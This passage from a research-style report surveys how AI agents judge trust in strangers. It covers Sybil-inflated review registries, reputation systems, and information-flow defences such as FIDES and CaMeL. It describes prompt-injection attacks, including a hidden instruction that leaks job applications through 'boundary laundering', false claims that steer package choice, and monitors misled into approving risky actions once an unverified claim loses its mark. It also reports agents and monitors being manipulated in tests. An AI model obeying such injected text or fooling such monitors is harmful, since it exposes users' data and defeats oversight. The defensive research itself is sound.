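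Buyers in the simulation always learned the true quality, and every justified challenge succeeded. Thefts are harder to notice and prove. If a publisher gains *g* from each theft and loses a stake with probability *p*, the stake has to exceed *g*/*p* to deter theft. For the converter, with one victim in ten noticing, that means $500 per customer, or $480,000 for 960 customers. A single stake for the whole package could be smaller, because at least one of the 960 would almost certainly notice. It would still have to exceed $43,000, which is the $48,000 gain from the fraud minus the $5,000 value of the publisher's reputation.

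Few people who give away a converter could deposit that much, but a large company could, so requiring large deposits favours rich publishers over honest ones. Somebody also has to judge the complaints, and a careless judge would let competitors take an honest publisher's money with false accusations.

### Limits based on who trusts whom

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), both by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, use a social network to decide which identities to accept. They assume that an attacker can create any number of Sybils but can persuade few honest people to form links with them. They also assume that the honest part of the network is well connected, so that a random route along its links can soon reach almost any part of it.

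Each participant sends out such routes, and a verifier accepts a newcomer if the newcomer's routes meet its own. Honest participants' routes usually meet. Routes from Sybils can reach the honest region only through the attacker's few links. Each participant forwards all routes that arrive over one link to the same next link, so routes that enter together stay together and can get only a limited number of Sybils accepted. In experiments with a million participants, SybilLimit accepted about 200 times fewer Sybils per link than SybilGuard.

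Neither system charges a fee, but people with few connections may fail the test. The assumption that links to attackers are rare is also doubtful for agents. Spam on Moltbook contained instructions to upvote and follow, and each agent that obeyed would have given the attacker another link. It would be safer to rely on links between owners who know each other.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies limited capacity to payments between agents. Each link in its network has a capacity in money. To pay a stranger $5, the bookkeeper's assistant needs one or more chains of trust to the stranger that can together carry $5. The system reserves that capacity while the payment is open. If the assistant reports a good result, the system releases the capacity and adds a direct $5 link between the two agents. If the assistant reports a bad result, the system permanently removes that capacity.

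At any moment, honest agents can together lose at most the total capacity of the links from them to attackers. For example, two $10 links limit the loss to $20. In tests with 10,000 fake identities (Sybils), this limit stayed the same, but under two rules based on total positive feedback, the approved amount was 10,000 times what it was with one identity. These results follow from the design of the rules, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

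New sellers can buy their first link for a fee equal to its capacity, so a new Sybil costs as much as the extra exposure it creates. The links come from a set of starting agents, and the guarantee depends on those agents being honest.

The limit applies at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system frees the capacity and the attacker can use it again. If the buyer reports being satisfied, the report even creates a new link to the attacker. Attackers can also pose as buyers and file false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. The design limits this damage to a multiple of what the attackers have paid honest sellers. For chains of up to six links, the multiple is at most five.

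The protection can also block honest agents' payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments on it. Even with the loosest limits they tested, half of the payments failed, 44 because the network lacked capacity and six because of limits on the chains. Nearly all payments succeeded in a denser artificial network, so fewer honest payments may fail as a market grows.

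AgentValve limits only payments, so it would not keep a malicious converter from stealing the bookkeeper's passwords.

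## How have reputation scores for AI agents worked in public use?

Most evidence on reputation among agents comes from simulations, in which researchers decide in advance which agents are honest. A large public system, ERC-8004, has also been running since January 2026. It is the Ethereum standard for registering agents, and it includes a registry of reviews that anyone can read. If the publisher of the invoice converter had an entry there, the bookkeeper's assistant could look up the publisher's score before installing the converter.

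In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review from the launch on 29 January to 13 May 2026. Their data covers Ethereum and two lower-fee blockchains that also host the registries, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

### Who can review whom

ERC-8004 has three registries, each a smart contract, or program that runs on a blockchain. The Identity Registry gives an agent a number and points to a file where the owner describes the agent and lists its services. The Reputation Registry stores reviews. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating a computation, but the researchers found no working copy of it on the three blockchains.

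Any blockchain account, or wallet, can review any agent except those its holder is registered as owning or operating. The reviewer doesn't have to pay a deposit or show that it has dealt with the agent. It submits a number and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as uptime, and can add a link to a file with evidence. It can later withdraw the review, which stays visible but no longer counts.

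The ban on reviewing one's own agent applies only to particular wallets, so an owner can open another wallet, send it a few cents and review the agent from there.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
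| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no reviews left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

### Empty registrations

Of the 173,473 registered agents, about 12,000 had a valid file that listed at least one service. The count covers services that owners declared, so some may not respond, although the paper's abstract calls them live. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file. Files were more common on BNB Smart Chain, but 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain, had the same description of a trading agent.

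Some of this is harmless. Platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out, and an account linked to one platform on Base passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it had received. An owner may also reserve an identity before the agent is ready. But few owners returned to their entries after setting them up. Xiong and colleagues classed only 0.9% of agents as genuine, meaning that the file was fairly complete and the owner had later done something with the entry. The bookkeeper's assistant would therefore learn almost nothing from seeing that a publisher is registered.

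### Reviews with no dealing behind them

About one in five registered agents had a review. Hardly any reviews included a payment receipt or a reference to a task, and many had no readable evidence file. Of the reviews with a readable file, 95.4% on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and all on BNB Smart Chain had no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

Reviewers might have dealt with the agents without documenting it, so the researchers checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the reviews. The other reviewers could have used a free service or paid from a different wallet, so their reviews weren't necessarily invented. However, some reviews on Base were for agents that had no file, and it is hard to see how a customer would have found those agents' services.

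Agents' scores on one blockchain also had little relation to their scores on another. Among 159 agents that claimed identities on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and had reviews on each, the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Nobody had verified that the paired identities belonged to the same agent, and nearly all the BNB scores were between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to compare. Even so, an assistant could not have used a publisher's score on one blockchain to predict its score on the other.

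### Why an average fails

The first difficulty is that the numbers don't share a scale. Reviewers use the same field for ratings out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. If an agent has a quality rating of 80 and somebody records revenue of $1,600, its average is 840. Filtering by tag removes only some of the confusion. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

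Even on a common scale, one extreme value can move an average anywhere. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, an attacker can bring the average to any target *τ* with a single review of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *n m*.

A single review of 190 raises the average of an agent with ten reviews from 80 to 90. A long record doesn't protect an agent, because the registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

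Software that reads the registry could ignore values outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then needs *k* reviews of 100, where

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*).

If an agent has ten reviews averaging 80, raising its average to 90 now takes ten fake reviews of 100, which cost less than three cents on Base. Most agents have far fewer than ten reviews, so they need fewer fake ones. An agent with a single review of 80 needs only one, and Xiong and colleagues found that one top rating was enough to bring the median agent on each blockchain to 90.

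The median, or middle value, is safe from a single absurd number, but it isn't much harder to manipulate with many ordinary ones. Suppose all ten honest reviews are exactly 80. Nine fake reviews of 100 leave the median at 80, the tenth raises it to 90 and the eleventh to 100. If opinions are divided, the median can be easier to move than the average. With five reviews of 60 and five of 100, the median is 80. One more review of 100 raises the median to 100, but the capped average only to about 82.

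The researchers compare the cost of a fake review with the money at stake. Agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The median is 259 times the $0.0027 cost of a fake review. This comparison is loose, because an agent's past income isn't what an attacker would gain by changing its score, and the study did not test whether manipulated scores led anyone to lose money. But fake reviews are so cheap that even a small gain would cover their cost. At the median fees, posting all 155,300 reviews on the three blockchains would have cost about $620, which is less than the bookkeeper could lose to one malicious package.

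### Are the flagged reviewers really Sybils?

A new wallet can't pay fees until someone sends it currency. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments and flagged reviewers whose money led back to a common source.

Two wallets can have the same first funder but different owners, for example when strangers withdraw currency from the same exchange to new wallets. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but an exchange can also pay out from an ordinary wallet, and they describe no step that removes such wallets. Zhang and colleagues, who designed AgentValve, cite the same figures more cautiously and describe the reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

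How much this weakens the result depends on the blockchain. On BNB Smart Chain, the 59.2% is 45 of 76 reviewers, and those 45 wrote about 96% of the reviews. Twenty wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all reviews there. They posted 6,295 of these reviews within 24 hours. Most gave a score of exactly 70. Even if an exchange had funded these wallets, they did not behave like independent customers.

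The evidence from Ethereum is weaker. Flagged reviewers there made up nearly three quarters of all reviewers but wrote only about 40% of the reviews. They averaged fewer than three reviews each, compared with about eleven for the others. Throwaway wallets would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary people who happened to use the same exchange and left a review or two.

On Base, 770 reviews included a payment receipt. Flagged reviewers wrote 93% of them, the same share as for reviews without evidence. The researchers conclude that a receipt means little because nobody checks it. But they also report that 669 reviews cited a payment number that matched a real payment, and at least 612 of these must have come from flagged reviewers. Their operators may have paid to look genuine or copied the numbers of other people's payments. The test may also have flagged paying customers whose wallets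 shared a funder for an innocent reason. The payment records can't settle which explanation is right, because all but one of the payments went into a shared escrow account that doesn't show which agent they were for.

The test can also miss Sybils. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. This is among the clearest cases in the study, but a rule that ignores funding from smart contracts would not flag it.

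The flagged reviewers' motives are also unclear. If they were mainly promoting agents, removing their reviews should lower scores. This happened on Ethereum, where the median fall was 7 points among agents that still had other reviews. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores instead rose by about 10 and 9 points, so some reviewers may have been giving competitors low scores. Part of the rise on Base may reflect mixed scales rather than manipulation, since reviewers there recorded thousands of yes-or-no answers as 1 or 0, which lower an average out of 100.

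The exact share of Sybils is therefore uncertain, especially on Ethereum. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, there are far fewer independent opinions than reviews. If the flagged reviews were removed, 77.9% of reviewed agents on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no reviews left. Another table in the paper gives 72.3% and 89.4%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### What the designers intended

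Xiong and colleagues report that the designers of ERC-8004 meant its registry to publish feedback and leave scoring and protection against Sybils to other software. The registry's summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers to include. The designers warn in the specification that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks, and they recommend independent validation over reviews for high-stakes work. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposer and took the response into account, but they still conclude that the registry does not work as a trust signal.

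The designers' position is a fair defence of the standard, but it doesn't help the bookkeeper's assistant. The assistant knows as little about the reviewers as about the publisher, so it can't tell which reviewers are honest. The designers expected others to build systems that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems existed yet, and the validation that would cover high-stakes cases was not running either. If the assistant counted only reviews from agents it already knows, it would keep Sybils out, but with so few genuine reviewers it would rarely find a review.

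Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard itself. A single test should distinguish working agents from reserved names, and each tag should have a fixed unit and range. Summaries should use a median, or an average that excludes extreme values, and should limit each reviewer's weight. On Base, one wallet had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. Every review should cite a payment or task that others can verify, or readers should at least be shown which reviews do. Influence should cost more as the value at stake rises, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses. They also propose treating wallets with a common funder as one reviewer and extending the ban on self-review to all wallets that share the owner's funder.

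They have not tested these changes, and some are easier to get around than others. Fixed units would remove the confusion about scales with little extra work for honest users. Requiring a payment would stop the cheapest fakes, but an attacker can pay its own agent from another wallet and get nearly all of the money back. Grouping reviewers by funder is difficult because many unrelated people fund their wallets through the same exchange. Treating an exchange's customers as one reviewer would discount the reviews of thousands of people, but exempting exchanges would let attackers avoid being grouped by funding their wallets through one.

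### Popularity on Moltbook and ClawHub

Forums have a simpler kind of reputation, such as karma. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested whether karma on the forum Moltbook reflects the quality of what an agent writes. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters, using a written scale from harmful to flawless.

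An agent's average rating had a correlation of 0.02 with its karma and 0.03 with its upvotes. In a sample of 5,000, chance alone could easily produce correlations this small. Agents with low ratings had a median karma of 117, and those with high ratings had 116. Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity and contains almost no information about trustworthiness.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because the judge is a questionable measure of trustworthiness. It was given only the text of three comments, not what the agents did or what happened to readers who believed them, so a well-written recommendation of a malicious package could score highly. The judge marked down low-rated agents mainly for weak reasoning, low effort and self-promotion, and most of them were not dangerous. It flagged only 18 attempts at prompt injection in 14,966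 ratings.

A second model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the comments again and largely agreed with the first, with a correlation of 0.85. The ratings therefore don't depend much on which model gives them, but they could still be wrong, since two models can make the same mistakes and the researchers report no comparison with human judges. A more direct test would track agents' recommendations over time and check whether high-karma agents promoted fewer harmful packages.

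The bookkeeper's assistant could ignore an uninformative score, but popularity on the skill marketplace ClawHub was misleading, because attackers had inflated the download counts and ratings of their malicious skills. Both ClawHub and ERC-8004 collected signs of approval without establishing that each came from a satisfied user. Downloads are especially poor evidence, because agents download a package before they know whether it works or is safe.

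### Pooling what agents learn

Chard and colleagues propose basing reputation on agents' shared experience instead of popularity. Agents increasingly keep memories of which tools and services failed, but these memories are private, so each agent has to discover the same failures itself. Their system, Cairn, lets an agent check what others have reported about a tool, website or peer before using it, and submit its own rating afterwards.

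A rating counts in full unless the agent gives it a lower weight, for example because it inspected a tool without using it. The agent can also add a written explanation. To make reporting take less effort, an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code has a small model rate each tool call automatically. This could reduce the bias towards polite reviews. But the small model reads only the call and an excerpt of the result, so it would probably not detect a converter that steals passwords. An attacker can also try to influence the rating through text in the result. Cairn instructs the model to give such attempts the lowest score.

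The scoring rule starts from the beta score and makes it more cautious. Let *μ* be the beta score and *n* the total weight of the ratings, which halves every three days. Cairn calculates a confidence *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3) and reports

*c μ* + (1 − *c*)/2.

An unknown package scores 0.5 with a confidence of zero, so an agent can tell it apart from one with mixed reviews. One perfect rating raises the score only to 0.54, compared with 0.67 for the beta score alone. A package that receives one perfect rating every day never scores above 0.72. To stay at the bookkeeper's threshold of 0.995, a package would need more than 100 perfect ratings a day. About two a day would keep it near 0.8, which is enough if she runs the package in a sandbox.

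Rapid forgetting suits services that break and get repaired, but it also helps cheats. Ten of the worst possible ratings lower a newcomer's score to 0.18. If nobody rates it for twelve days, the score returns to 0.48, almost that of a stranger, so a cheat can recover without changing its name. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad did recover this way. The system detected them again, but only after other agents had dealt with them.

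The simulations also showed that detecting liars requires some agents to keep dealing with doubtful peers. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified almost all the liars. When they dealt only with peers above a minimum score and confidence, doubtful peers got no new ratings, and detection almost collapsed. In a separate test on Cairn's real records, warnings about bad tools were hard to find. Searching for a task that a tool had been used for returned the tool in the first five results only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad, compared with 72% for other tools. An assistant that searches for an invoice converter and sees no complaints may therefore have missed them.

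Cairn also depends on an honest majority. When a minority of simulated agents gave every peer the lowest score, honest agents kept good reputations. As these attackers approached half of the population, Cairn began to classify nearly all honest agents as bad. Agents need an API key to submit ratings, but this is a weak barrier if one person can obtain many keys. The researchers acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. If even half of the flagged reviewers on Base were Sybils writing at the average rate, they would have produced nearly half of all reviews there.

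## Can tracking where content came from keep it from steering an agent?

Ratings are of little use to the bookkeeper's assistant if one person can write most of them. The assistant could instead check where a post or package came from. It can weigh the origin as information, or its owner can use the origin to limit what the content may influence.

### Signed histories and labels

A signed history gives the assistant information to weigh. The converter's writer computes a digital fingerprint of the files and signs it, and anyone who changes the package later adds a signed entry with the new fingerprint. The assistant can detect a copy that somebody altered along the way by comparing its own copy with the latest entry and following the entries back, but this check cannot detect a package that was malicious from the start.

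Few agent systems seem to keep records that reveal tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works related to recording what agents do and finds little reporting of such records. It also distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, because a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

A valid signature can make a false claim more convincing. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, had agents choose between two packages, where one package's description contained a false claim about the other. In one test, the agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, it still did so in 69, and it cited the signature in half of its replies as a reason to believe the claim.

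Information-flow control doesn't rely on the agent to weigh anything. Software outside the model labels data according to its origin, and the labels determine what the data may influence. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s for ordinary programs. For the bookkeeper's assistant, it would work like this:

1. The bookkeeper asks for an invoice converter. The software treats her request as trusted.
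2. The assistant fetches the Moltbook post. The software labels the post untrusted because it comes from a public forum.
3. The model reads the post and writes a summary that includes the package's name. Both inherit the untrusted label, even if the model has reworded everything.
4. The model proposes a command to install the package. The command depends on the name, so it is untrusted too.
5. The software checks the command against a policy that lets only trusted data determine what the assistant installs. It blocks the command or asks the bookkeeper.

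A result is trusted only if everything that went into it is trusted. Labels can protect secrets in a similar way. If the invoices are labelled "secret", a reply that draws on both the invoices and the post is secret as well as untrusted. A policy against posting secret data would stop the assistant from publishing clients' names, even if the post had led the model to try.

The check does not depend on who wrote the post. A well-rated stranger's post gets the same label as anyone else's, so an attacker gains nothing from fake accounts or inflated ratings. This is the main argument for using information-flow control to defend against strangers.

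### Separating planning from reading

If one model does everything, labelling means that once the model has read the post, the software has to treat all its later actions as untrusted, even those unrelated to the post. Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, reduce this problem with an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. A planner chooses the actions without reading untrusted text, which is left to a second model, the reader, that has no tools.

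*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's context untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without the content entering its context. It can also send the reader a query about the content, and the answer must take a fixed form, such as yes or no. Before each consequential action, a separate program checks the labels against the policy, so the decision to allow the action doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

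*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues) introduced CaMeL, which fixes the plan before any data arrives. Its planner sees only trusted information, such as the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a Python program (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). If the bookkeeper wanted a summary of the forum's advice on converters, the program would fetch the posts, have the reader summarise them and save the result. An interpreter runs the program, tracks what each value depends on and can check policies before each tool call.

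The agent can therefore take only actions that the plan already contains, a guarantee that Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. A post may affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, for example if the program saves posts about PDF files and skips the rest, but the post cannot add a step that uploads the bookkeeper's passwords.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not cover the data that goes into each action. If the plan is to install whichever converter the posts recommend, a malicious post can supply the converter's name without changing the plan. Preventing this requires a policy on the install tool.

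Costa and colleagues also assume that the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions are trustworthy. Since an installed skill package becomes part of the agent's instructions, the checks have to stop a malicious package before installation.

### Security and lost usefulness

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as making a payment or booking a hotel, and 35 goals that attackers pursue through prompt injections hidden in the agent's tool results.

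With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded, so hiding data from the planner was not enough to stop them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. The basic planner was presumably subject to the same checks, which would have blocked many of its actions once it had read untrusted text. Without the checks, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner.

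CaMeL's security comes with a larger drop in completed tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The paper reports that no attack succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 30% of tasks when there was no attack, less than half the undefended agent's rate. *AgentSys* proposes a competing defence, and reports that it completed 64% of tasks and that 0.78% of attacks on it succeeded.

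CaMeL reduces task success less when the model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's planner has to write a program before seeing any data, so it benefits from being good at programming.

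However, these tests ran CaMeL without any policies, so they measure only how much fixing the plan in advance lowers performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The bookkeeper would need those checks to stop a post from determining what her assistant installs.

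### Where tracking breaks down

Tracking is harder in a language model than in an ordinary program, where software can follow a value from one memory location to the next. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, identify three difficulties:

- **Paraphrase:** A model can rewrite a malicious passage so thoroughly that none of the original wording remains.
- **Influence on choices:** A post can persuade the assistant to use a different tool without any of the post's text appearing in the command.
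- **Memory:** The assistant might save a note on Monday that the converter is well recommended and act on it on Friday. If the software did not store the label with the note, the assistant can no longer tell that the advice came from a stranger.

A cautious system avoids the first two problems by treating as untrusted everything a model writes after reading untrusted text. This also blocks actions that the text did not influence. A more precise system has to estimate whether the text influenced an action, and that estimate can be wrong.

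Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to make such estimates. For each sensitive action, it checks the untrusted sources for copied text and similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have done the same if the source had been replaced with neutral text. It also stores labels alongside memories so that the labels carry over between sessions.

The team tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that it had created, half of which were designed so that untrusted content influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms among the other 200. A baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, so it flagged the two halves almost equally often. Repeated paraphrase and reuse of memory accounted for most of NeuroTaint's misses.

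The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the team adapted it. The team also chose scenarios around the difficulties that NeuroTaint was designed to handle. FIDES is meant to block risky actions even if some would have turned out to be harmless, but blocking those harmless ones counted as false alarms in the test.

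NeuroTaint examines records after the agent has finished, so it would not have stopped the converter from stealing passwords. But it could trace a leak to the post that caused it, so that a reputation system can penalise the right peer.

Tracking can also fail in the ordinary code around the model. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can leak a secret when a program skips a step. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a public note to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if an account balance is low, and sends an email if the note still says "rich". When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret, and the email reveals that the balance is high.

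A second leak comes from the loop that restarts CaMeL's program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL's tracking does not cover the loop. An attacker who can trigger enough attempts can learn the secret one bit at a time. FIDES also leaves a gap by deliberately not tracking secrets that affect only which steps the agent takes.

Garby and colleagues propose an alternative, the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label that is passed on at every step of a computation. They proved a property called noninterference and checked the proof by computer. Roughly, changing the untrusted input cannot change the probability of any trusted result, leaving aside whether the program finishes. A program can override a label only with an explicit instruction, `endorse`, which reviewers can find and examine.

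An agent written in this language completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL running without its policy checks. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The proof covers how labels spread, but someone still has to write sensible policies and decide what to endorse.

### Passing content from one agent to another

Labels can disappear when one agent gives work to another, even if both use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that served one user. The user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A database agent retrieved the applications, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. CaMeL kept the instruction away from both agents' planners. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent sent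 the applications to the colleague and the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use that data in requests to each other.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables, and the receiving planner reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and variables keep their labels when they move between agents. The team tested it on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and setting. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

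| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks rarely succeeded against CaMeL, and in each agent all those that did were due to boundary laundering. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so this benchmark can no longer show whether CaMeL helps it. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large-scale test.

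Multi-CaMeL depends on every agent running the same interpreter. The bookkeeper can arrange this for her own agents, but not for a stranger's. If her assistant sends labelled data to another owner's agent, that agent's software may ignore the labels, so her assistant has to check for secrets before sending anything. A stranger's agent can also label its own messages as trusted, so the safe rule is to treat everything from another owner's agent as untrusted, whatever its label.

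This rule works without the stranger's cooperation, but it discards useful information. Advice from a peer that inspected the converter's code gets the same label as advice from a peer that copied a post. Senders could sign their labels to preserve the difference, but the assistant would then have to decide which owners label honestly. A signed history of the package avoids part of this problem, because the assistant can check the original writer's signature itself, no matter who passed the package on.

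### How an unverified claim comes to look verified

Many agents record doubts about a claim only in ordinary text, which other models then summarise. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied what happens when a summary keeps the claim but drops the doubt. The experiment used monitors, which are models that approve or refuse an agent's actions. Hu wrote 40 requests that a monitor should approve only with verified permission, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each request came with one of four versions of a note, which either made no claim about permission, reported a planning agent's claim of permission but marked it "UNVERIFIED", said only that the action was authorised, or said that the authorisation was verified.

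The table shows how often five of the eleven monitors approved these requests.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Claim alone | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

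For the first four monitors, a claim with no mark worked almost as well as a verified one. The mark had no effect on Mistral-7B. Removing the mark also removed the statement that the claim came from a planning agent, so the difference between the two middle versions can't be attributed to one word alone.

Hu then tested whether ordinary processing removes the mark when there is no attacker. Models that summarised the notes dropped the claim's unverified status in 10% to 13% of cases, and models that shortened the notes for storage in memory dropped it in 36% to 90%. When a note passed through both steps before reaching a monitor, approval of the risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor.

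A better summariser kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases, but monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summariser often stated the authorisation first and added at the end that verification was unavailable, so it was no longer clear that the authorisation itself was in doubt. Instructing monitors to reject unverified claims helped some models but made others refuse legitimate requests or approve risky ones more often.

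The same could happen to advice about the converter. A peer might write that it hasn't read the code but the package seems safe, and after two summaries the assistant's memory might contain only the claim that the package is safe. Hu recommends storing a claim's status as separate data attached to the claim, where a summariser cannot reword it. Hu did not build such a system, but information-flow labels work on this principle. Most of the monitors were small open models, so the approval rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

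### Acting on what peers say

Information-flow control doesn't require judging whether the sender is trustworthy when the owner can fix a task's steps in advance. For example, the assistant can forward the latest Moltbook post to the bookkeeper in the same way whatever the post says. But agents often join a platform to learn something and act on it. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Finding and installing a good converter is such a task.

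Louck and colleagues tested CaMeL on choices of this kind. They wrote the policies themselves, because CaMeL has none for package registries. A strict policy stopped all 131 attacks that had worked against undefended agents, but it also blocked all 348 honest choices. A permissive policy allowed every honest choice and stopped no attacks. Trusting package names that came from the packages' own publishers also stopped no attacks, because every name in the registry came from its publisher. The bookkeeper's request doesn't name a package, so the name has to come from someone else.

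The assistant could ask her before each installation, which would leave the decision with her. But Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such prompts and that attackers can persuade them to approve. She also knows no more about the publisher than her assistant does.

The reader could instead choose from a fixed list. A choice among eight packages conveys only three bits of information, which is too little to contain a command but enough to select a malicious package if one is on the list. The restriction makes her safe only if she would accept any package on the list.

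Her software could also endorse a package name after a check, for example if a publisher she has used before signed the package or if enough customers have had good results with it. Identity and reputation then matter again, but only for this decision. The rest of the post stays untrusted, so she can trust the recommendation without letting the post control her assistant in other ways.

### Who may make claims about whom

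A platform could also limit which claims reach the agent. The false statements in Louck and colleagues' experiments contained no instructions. For example, one package was described as the maintained successor to a supposedly discontinued competitor. Most defences let such a statement through because it comes from a legitimate publisher and is relevant to the user's request.

Louck and colleagues propose checking a publisher's standing, meaning its right to make claims about a subject. Their rule accepts a claim if the publisher is talking about itself or if the platform has named it as an authority on that kind of claim. A publisher may describe its own package, but it has no standing to say that a competitor's package is dead. The rule doesn't require checking whether the claim is true. A language model extracts the claims from each description, then the software looks up who published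 the description and removes any sentence whose claim the publisher lacks standing to make.

This stopped 130 of the 131 attacks and changed none of the 348 honest choices. The check flagged only 0.9% of 645 pairs of real packages or products. Across thirteen other models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and removing the sentence defeated about nine in ten of those attacks. Newer models were not always safer. In a test that recorded which package the agent tried to install, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 cases.

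The attacks were all synthetic, and the extraction is less reliable than the rule. When two language models screened the same 600 pairs, one flagged six and the other flagged four, but they agreed on only two. Attackers who knew about the check could get past it with vaguer wording, but this changed only 6 of 348 decisions.

A larger limitation is that publishers can still lie about their own packages. If the converter's publisher wrote the Moltbook post, the claim that thousands of agents use the converter would pass. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not stop ToolHijacker, an attack that works through the tool's own description.

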